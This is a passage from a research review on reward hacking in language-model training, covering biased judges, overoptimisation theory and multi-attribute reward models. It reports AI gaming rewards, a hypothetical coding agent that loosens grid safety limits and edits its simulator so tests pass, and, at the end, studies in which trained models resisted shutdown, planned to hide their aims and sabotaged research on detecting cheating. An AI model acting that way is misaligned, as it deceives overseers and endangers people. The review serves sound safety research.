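Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, whose prompts contain detailed instructions. They tried four biases on each data set: particular words (such as "empower" or a closing "feel free"), a warm tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part layout. The clean judge is also a language model and may have its own biases. However, when two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average.

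Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the biased reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never took up the warm tone on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers rarely have these features. The table compares the hacked runs with training on the clean score alone. The "trained skill" is the score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the VerInstruct runs and the score on HealthBench for the others. Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness and WritingBench measures writing.

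| Training data | Bias | Trained skill | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| | None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| | Words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| | Layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| HealthBench | Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| | None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| | Words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| | Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
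| | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The self-praise bias lowered instruction following by 9.6 points and HealthBench scores by 11.3 points, leaving both models worse than the untrained one. A contained error would only have added useless boasting to answers that were otherwise as good as before. The other biases also lowered the trained skill in every hacked run, so all six errors spread.

Outside the trained skill, the results are mixed. The two models trained on HealthBench with biases towards certain words and a warm tone came closest to containment. They kept a small part of their medical improvement and scored within 0.1 of the unbiased run on the other two tests. Training on HealthBench with a bias towards self-praise lowered all three scores, including Arena-Hard, where the model scored 2.1 points below the unbiased one. After training on VerInstruct, however, the self-praising model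 scored 2 points above the unbiased one on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same tricks, so a steady score there is weak evidence that quality held up. Differences of a point or less could also be due to chance.

Some of the harm may be direct, because a closing sentence about how well the answer meets the request can itself break an instruction about length or how to end. Wang and colleagues do not separate this effect from a general loss of skill. The bonus was also large, a third of the highest possible reward, whereas the biases of ordinary judges are often subtler.

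### Which biases does the policy exploit first?

Hacking began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. Wang and colleagues define its start as the point where the biased reward has diverged from the clean one and the feature has become common among the top-scoring answers. They propose that hacking starts sooner if the feature often appears in good answers early in training, because rewarding those answers also makes the feature more common.

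They measure this with an odds ratio. Let $B$ mean that an answer has the feature and $T$ that its clean score is above 0.5. Then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid \text{not } T)\big)}.$$

If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in poor answers. The table gives the ratios over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began.

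| Data | Bias | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise clearly fits the explanation, but the smaller differences may not mean much. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Both times, the layout bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet hacking of the layout bias began more than 180 steps later. The ratio for the word bias varied by 0.12 between repeats.

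They also propose that hacking, once it has begun, spreads faster when the model can easily produce the feature. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words in 100% of 300 attempts, the tone in 99%, self-praise in 95% and the layout in 66%. With the 0.5 bonus, the share of HealthBench answers with the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, while the share of VerInstruct answers with the favoured layout took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. This explanation rests on a single difficult feature, but it is plausible because training can only reinforce what the policy already produces.

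A smaller bonus mostly delayed the hacking. On HealthBench, the word bias took hold at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. For the layout bias, the rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues don't report test scores for these repeats, so it is unclear whether a smaller bonus does less harm in the end.

Self-praise was the last bias to appear on both data sets, but it did the most damage to the trained skill. A developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have missed it.

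### How a 2% answer takes over

A bias that has little effect at first can come to dominate because optimisation magnifies small differences in reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a policy that can give only three answers to a prompt. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which could reward self-praise, for example.

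| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The poor answer has the highest reward, but only by 0.02, and the policy rarely gives it. On the policy's starting outputs, the proxy and true quality correlate at 0.88, so an ordinary check of the scorer would find little wrong.

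Suppose training maximises the proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering $\lambda$ weakens the penalty and so increases optimisation pressure. Gans works out the rows for the start and the limit, and the rows between them follow from the same formula.

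| $\lambda$ | Good | Fair | Poor | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Limit at 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, the policy mainly replaces fair answers with good ones, which improves quality. Once the fair answers are gone, the only way to raise the reward is to replace good answers with poor ones. The odds of a poor answer over a good one grow by a factor of $e^{0.02/\lambda}$, which is 1.2 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 55 at $\lambda = 0.005$. The proxy reward rises throughout, but only slightly while quality collapses.

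The harm compounds, but only up to a limit. The proxy differs from true quality by at most $e = 0.28$, so the $2e$ bound limits the loss to 0.56. The actual loss, compared with always giving the good answer, is 0.5.

Gans also derives a general result, that the damage depends on how the spurious score varies with true quality. If it were equally common at every level of quality, its effect would cancel out, and more optimisation would still improve the answers, but more slowly. In the example, it is highest for the worst answer. This may also be why self-praise, the feature most typical of poor answers in CHERRL, did the most harm there.

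### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured curves of this shape several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, so that they could calculate the true reward of any output. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy.

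They measured the policy's drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of output $y$ before and after optimisation. It is zero if nothing has changed. In Gans's example, true quality peaks at a KL of about 0.6, and a policy that always gives the poor answer has a KL of 3.9.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed one formula when the researchers picked the best of $n$ samples by proxy score, and another when they used reinforcement learning:

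$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

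Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found sudden drops as they enlarged their networks. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty on drift only had the effect of stopping early, with no better gold score for the same drift, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

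Removing one known bias may not prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar curve for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for a bias towards length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data to the formula. In their model, the true gain can be at most

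$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, that happens at a KL of 8.7. Ten times as much data would move the point to 11.0 and raise the largest possible gain by only 12%.

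A formula of this type closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The formula gives a ceiling but doesn't explain why quality falls. Both sets of experiments also use a single overall score, so they can't show which dimensions get worse.

### When does a penalty on drift help?

Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward then rises in fixed proportion to the proxy, half as fast if the true reward and the noise have equal variance. This kind of noise makes optimisation less effective, but it doesn't explain a curve in which the true reward falls.

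*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result can be very different if extreme errors are more common. It writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. If the proxy is heavy-tailed because of its errors, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no drift.

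Such a policy almost always behaves normally but occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose we want to raise its average reward by about 10. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, with a light tail, where that chance is $e^{-x}$.

| Size of error | Share of outputs needed | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
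| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The larger the errors, the less often the policy has to produce them to raise its proxy reward. With a heavy tail, huge errors are not rare enough to offset this advantage, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger. Nearly all of the policy's outputs are then the same as before, and its true reward is no better than the starting model's, even though its proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic. With a light tail, huge errors are rare enough to cancel the advantage.

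The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. If the penalty on drift has a fixed weight, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift will both grow, possibly along with true quality. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on drift, because improving ordinary answers uses up some of that limit, and a policy that can produce extreme errors gets more reward by using the limit for those errors instead.

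Bounding the reward prevents this failure, so it can't happen with a rubric score that stays between 0 and 1. But a bound can create a new error where extreme results matter. A stock-trading agent whose reward had a floor, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. Light tails alone don't guarantee this. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exactly right about outputs more than 1 from the average. On the rest, it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 that average zero at every level of true reward.

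If we select only outputs with a proxy score above 6, almost all of them will be mediocre. About one output in 800 is mediocre but scores above 6 because of a lucky error, while only one in a billion is good enough to merit that score. Raising the cutoff doesn't fix this. As the cutoff rises, average quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the least luck to pass. It can't go any higher than 1.

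Kwa and colleagues checked the reward distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text with an extreme reward. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and results from two small, older models are weak evidence about current ones.

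Light-tailed errors make the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, and that the features that win undeserved reward also make answers worse. CHERRL supports this view because quality fell even though its bonus had a fixed size, which ruled out extreme errors.

### Detecting and repairing a bias during training

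If harm grows with training, developers could watch for it and stop or repair the scorer. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, without seeing the clean score, and estimates when hacking began. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six hacked runs, with 82 of those in the layout run, where the change was gradual. Simpler monitors, which examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All of these tricks left visible marks, such as a repeated phrase. A bias towards plausible but false claims could be much harder to detect.

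Repairing the scorer can also go wrong. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a task where an output succeeds only if it satisfies two conditions, such as the right format and a correct answer. Developers might audit the format scorer by checking how often it ranks a successful output above a failed one. For a perfect format scorer, this figure is

$$1 - \frac{q}{2},$$

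where $q$ is the share of failures that already have the right format. The scorer gives those failures full marks, as it should, and so can't tell them from successes.

As the policy masters the format, $q$ rises and the audit result falls, even if the scorer has not gotten worse. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96 and the audit result fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance. The scorer still ranked successes above outputs with the wrong format 99.5% of the time.

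Developers who take this for a fault might retrain the scorer on the policy's latest outputs. If they label those outputs by overall success, the format scorer starts to learn about correctness instead, and if they label them by format, it has hardly any badly formatted examples to learn from. In a study of reports on heart recordings, retraining on overall success made a scorer worse at recognising failures in its own dimension, and those failures became more common. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented the damage.

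### When does more capability make a fixed reward catastrophic?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who also analysed what happens when a reward confuses means with ends, study the most extreme case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), where an agent understands its surroundings perfectly and fully maximises an imperfect reward. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what designers could get from an agent that knows nothing. This is a stronger sense of the word than Kwa and colleagues use.

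One example is a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that made random changes would probably never get one accepted.

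Designers could fix this particular reward once they saw the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there are too many such problems to rule out in advance. To keep the expected result above the threshold $v$, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designers want. Here $\epsilon$ is roughly the value of the world after a capable agent has pursued an arbitrary goal, and $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

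The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to identify a good outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. If the agent can reach only one in a million outcomes, the reward has to identify about a million good ones before one of them is likely to be reachable.

With $v = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. Describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, they suggest, and a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

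They also prove that a weaker agent can benefit from an imperfect reward. However few bits of information the designers provide, some combination of reward and penalty on drift makes the agent do better than one that knows nothing, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. As in Gans's example, the benefit from moderate optimisation disappears when optimisation is extreme.

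Several of the theorem's conditions don't match current practice. It assumes that designers finalise the reward before the agent learns about the world, but developers revise rewards when they see bad behaviour. It also assumes complete optimisation, as does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. Language models usually run with frozen parameters after training, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether frozen systems can be dangerous in the same way. Finally, the theorem requires the reward to depend only on outcomes, so it doesn't cover rewards that directly forbid certain actions, such as editing the simulator.

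The least realistic condition is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, so one example gives the value of every outcome in its group. $p$ is then the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that $p$ could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may all be possible or all be impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but less plausible for a group as broad as "the lights stay on", which a capable agent could almost always reach somehow. With $p$ close to 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls from 4 million bits to 4 bits.

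## Are the dimensions separate inside the scorer and inside the trained model?

An error in one dimension can spread to others inside the scorer or the policy, whatever the aggregation rule. A weighted sum treats its scores as separate quantities, but a single model often produces all of them. The policy also has only one set of parameters, which every update changes.

### Many scores from one representation

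A reward model that scores several dimensions is usually a language model with several small outputs, called heads. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, which is its internal representation. Each head multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds them up:

$$r_k = w_k \cdot h.$$

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a well-known multi-attribute reward model, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It has 8 billion parameters and 19 heads, for dimensions such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They took the representation from an ordinary reward model with one overall score and kept it frozen while fitting the heads. All 19 scores are therefore computed from the same representation, which was already trained to predict which answer people prefer overall.

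Suppose neat formatting shifts the representation by $\delta$ without changing the content. Score $k$ then changes by $w_k \cdot \delta$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector of head $k$. The score is unchanged only if $w_k$ is at right angles to $\delta$. If the heads' weight vectors point in similar directions, all the scores move together.

This matters for the total because independent errors partly cancel and shared ones don't. If ten equally weighted scores each have an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors correlate at $\rho$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

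$$\sqrt{\frac{1+9\rho}{10}}.$$

That is 0.32 for independent errors, 0.74 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.95 at $\rho = 0.9$. The $2e$ bound is the same in all three cases because it already allows for every error being in the same direction. A shared representation makes that worst case more common.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) looked for this kind of sharing in ArmoRM and in Skywork, a reward model of the same size with a single score. He compared pairs of better and worse answers that differed in helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, and found the direction in the representation that corresponded to each difference. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

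Nadaf also listed the ten parts of each network that contributed most to the score for each kind of pair. Any two of Skywork's lists shared nine or ten parts, and any two of ArmoRM's shared six to eight. ArmoRM is less uniform inside, but still far from a set of separate scorers. The lists don't show which parts the score depends on. When Nadaf replaced each part's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one, the largest contributors were not the parts that changed the score most. He ran that check on only one pair per dimension.

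Even the directions seem less specific than their names. Pushing the representation towards "confidence" raised the score in both models, and so did pushing it towards "hedging". Since these are close to opposites, both directions probably partly encode general answer quality.

### A correction that couples the scores

Most of ArmoRM's scores correlated strongly with its verbosity score, so adding them up would have rewarded long answers many times over. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

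$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

with $\lambda_k$ chosen to make the correlation between $r_k'$ and verbosity zero on a reference set of answers. A further small network then reads the prompt and sets the weights, which add up to 1, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem.

The correction removes a shared bias but creates a new link between the dimensions. If the verbosity head is wrong by one point and every $\lambda_k$ is 0.8, every corrected score is wrong by 0.8, and so is the total. Without the correction, the same mistake would change the total only by verbosity's weight, which might be 0.05. The correction is still worthwhile if the bias it removes is larger than the verbosity head's errors.

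On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its representation. It gained most on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and on reasoning, and lost a little on easy chat. The representation evidently held useful information that the single score did not capture. But RewardBench doesn't test the policy that results from training on ArmoRM. Also, the zero correlation with verbosity holds only for answers like those in the reference set.

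### When should two scores agree?

Heads learn from ratings that are correlated with each other. People rated the answers in NVIDIA's data sets *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024) on helpfulness and four other dimensions. The table gives the correlation of each of those four with helpfulness.

| Dimension | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
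| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness and the two are nearly one dimension. This is partly because HelpSteer's instructions told annotators to judge whether an answer "covers everything required in the instruction" as part of correctness, and an answer that leaves out half of what the user asked for is also unhelpful. The correlations also depend on the sample of answers. Coherence predicts helpfulness less well in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer because stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 answers and nearly all of them were coherent.

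A high correlation can also come from the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of something colours every rating of it. A teacher who likes an essay's style may mark its argument too generously. The difference between halo and a true correlation between qualities is invisible in the correlation itself. Imagine two judges whose ratings of clarity and correctness both correlate at 0.6. The first judge is accurate, and the two qualities really do correlate at 0.6. For the second judge the true correlation is only 0.2, but an overall impression, which varies as much as each quality does, enters both ratings. The correlation between the ratings is then

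$$\frac{0.2+1}{1+1} = 0.6.$$

Training on these two judges would have different results. Take the earlier weights of 0.6 for correctness, 0.2 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity, and suppose the policy makes an answer two points clearer without changing anything else. The first judge's total rises by 0.4. If the extra clarity also raises the second judge's overall impression by one point, its clarity score rises by three points and the other two scores by one each, so its total rises by 1.4. The halo effect has raised the reward for each point of clarity from 0.2 to 0.7, so the policy trains as if the designers' weights were badly wrong, even though they are correct. Of the 1.0 in undeserved reward, 0.6 comes through the correctness score because it has the largest weight.

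### Do language models judge one dimension at a time?

In 2024, language models seemed to be poor at rating criteria separately. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o make about 12,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard, rating five criteria each time. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated ones. The table shows how strongly each criterion's ratings correlated with each of the three factors, which the researchers named themselves.

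| Criterion | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Completeness, correctness and style mostly reflected one factor. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style, which is high for two things a writer can vary independently. Safety was almost unrelated to the rest, perhaps because few of the questions raised safety issues.

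Feuer and colleagues also edited one model's answers and had a related judge, GPT-4o-mini, score them again. Making the tone sarcastic lowered the model's overall score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. They did not report whether sarcasm also lowered the ratings for correctness, which would have been a direct test of halo.

A follow-up paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), used four other judges and found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. The five ratings left 26% of the variation in the same judge's overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. Developers who want a known weighting should therefore have a program add up the scores, because a judge asked for a total may use some other rule.

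None of these correlations measures halo, since strong answers tend to be good in several ways at once. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real quality in an audit of 12 language models that graded student essays. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting data. He fitted a model that predicts each mark from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Halo should then appear as a correlation across criteria in the differences between actual and predicted marks. For example, a judge that marks an essay higher than predicted on grammar would also tend to mark it higher than predicted on argument and structure.

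On Brazilian exam essays with five criteria, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges. Sunkavalli had planned to compare it with trained human raters who had marked English essays, and whose average was 0.15. By that comparison, the judges narrowly passed his threshold for having more halo than people. But the languages, essays and criteria all differed. He therefore had 11 of the judges mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

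| Essay set | Judges' range | Judges' median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. Sunkavalli added this check after registration and considers the question unresolved, partly because the measure is unstable. The same human raters' halo scores had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when he analysed them without the judges.

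The jump may arise because the analysis combines 11 judges with only two people, so an essay's estimated quality mostly follows the judges' common opinion. When a person disagrees with that opinion about a whole essay, their scores deviate on every criterion at once, and the method counts this as halo. If all the judges shared an undeserved good impression of an essay, the method would count it as quality instead. They could plausibly share such impressions, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that language models from different companies often repeat one another's mistakes. The audit is therefore weak evidence that judges have less halo than people, though it is good evidence that judges differ in halo.

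### One question at a time

Halo comes partly from how developers ask for the scores. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call, without access to their other marks. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. This method needs one call per criterion for each essay, instead of one call per essay.

Scoring a whole rubric in one call can also cause what *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference, where a judge's verdict on one criterion changes when other criteria are added, removed or reordered, even though the answer is the same. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave a different verdict on 11% of criteria when it judged them together instead of one at a time, and only 36% of answers kept all their verdicts. Repeating the same call with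 a different random seed changed at most 2%, so chance can't explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B changed 27% of its verdicts. A badly written criterion may therefore do harm beyond its own weight by altering the verdicts on sound criteria.

The same work trains judges to give the same verdicts in a joint call as they would in separate calls. This raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with its own separate verdicts from 82% to 87% on HealthBench and from 77% to 91% on a set of scientific questions. Qwen3-32B's agreement on HealthBench did not improve. The training makes a judge more consistent, but it also teaches the judge to repeat any errors in its separate verdicts.

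### Separating length from quality

Reward-model designers have tried both separating the dimensions and exploiting the links between them. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains two heads on a shared representation, one to correlate with an answer's length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. It then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other. Unlike ArmoRM's correction, this shapes the representation while the reward model is being trained, and no length score remains whose errors could affect the other dimension.

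Both methods define separation as a lack of correlation, but a score that is uncorrelated with length overall can still depend on length within each prompt. For example, it might rise with length on half the prompts and fall on the other half. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it would still reward padding on the first half.

Removing length also leaves every other bias in place. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The gold score rose modestly when they picked the best of up to 405 answers by ODIN's score, but fell when they used ODIN to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

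### Training an overall score and attribute scores together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the dimensions share more. Their model, SMORM, has one head that learns an overall score from pairs of better and worse answers, and other heads that learn from ratings of separate attributes, such as HelpSteer2's. Both kinds of training adjust the same representation. The idea is that pairs are plentiful but contain little information about why an answer is better, while attribute ratings contain more but are scarce.

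For comparison, they also trained the two kinds of reward model separately and added their scores. This combination did better than ODIN on the unfamiliar prompts, but in best-of-$n$ selection it did worse than the overall model alone, because the attribute model had too little data and its errors made the sum less accurate. SMORM did best in selection and in reinforcement learning, where the gold score kept rising along with SMORM's own score. Using only SMORM's overall head worked about as well as using all the heads, so the attribute ratings had apparently improved the representation itself.

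Training a shared representation improved both the overall head and the attribute heads. With a small base model and 40,000 pairs, the overall head's average on RewardBench rose from 64.2 to 71.0, and its safety score rose from 66.2 to 81.1. With a larger base model, the average of the attribute heads rose from 66.0 to 79.9. A shared representation can therefore spread corrections as well as flaws, and which effect dominates depends on the data. ArmoRM's frozen representation could not benefit in this way because fitting the heads did not change it.

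Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a kind of guarantee. If attribute ratings and overall preferences tend to agree, then

$$\text{average attribute score} \;\ge\; c \times \text{overall score} - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. This is weaker than containment. It concerns the scores that the model predicts, which may be wrong, and it covers only their average, so one attribute can collapse while others make up for it. In HelpSteer2, one of the attributes in that average is verbosity, where a higher score means a wordier answer. The gold model gives a single score as well, so the experiments can't show whether any dimension got worse.

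SMORM's advantage may also matter less for stronger models. When the test on unfamiliar prompts was repeated with a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 2-billion-parameter one, even the ordinary single-score model showed no clear reward hacking, though SMORM still did better.

### How one lesson changes other behaviour

Even perfectly separate scorers would train a single policy. When an update makes output $a$ more likely, it also changes the probability of every other output $b$, including answers to unrelated prompts. For a small update, the change is roughly

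$$\Delta \log \pi(b) \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla \log \pi(a) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(b),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $A$ is the advantage of $a$, and each gradient $\nabla$ lists how much every parameter affects that output's log-probability. This has the same form as the expression for a flaw in a shared representation. If the two outputs depend on the parameters in unrelated ways, the product is zero and the lesson stays where it was taught. If they depend on them in similar ways, $b$ becomes more likely too, though no scorer ever saw it.

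Two studies from 2025 found that exploiting a faulty reward can change behaviour in this way. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained several models to imitate over a thousand answers that exploit a flawed grading method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited other kinds of grading, and tended to choose less knowledgeable graders when they could. GPT-4.1 also began to give harmful advice and resist being shut down, though the examples contained neither behaviour.

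Imitating examples is different from discovering an exploit during training on a reward, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The reward measured only whether the programs seemed to pass their tests.

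The model became worse on every measure of misconduct at about the point when it learned to cheat. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When asked to help with research on detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misconduct persisted when it acted as an agent.

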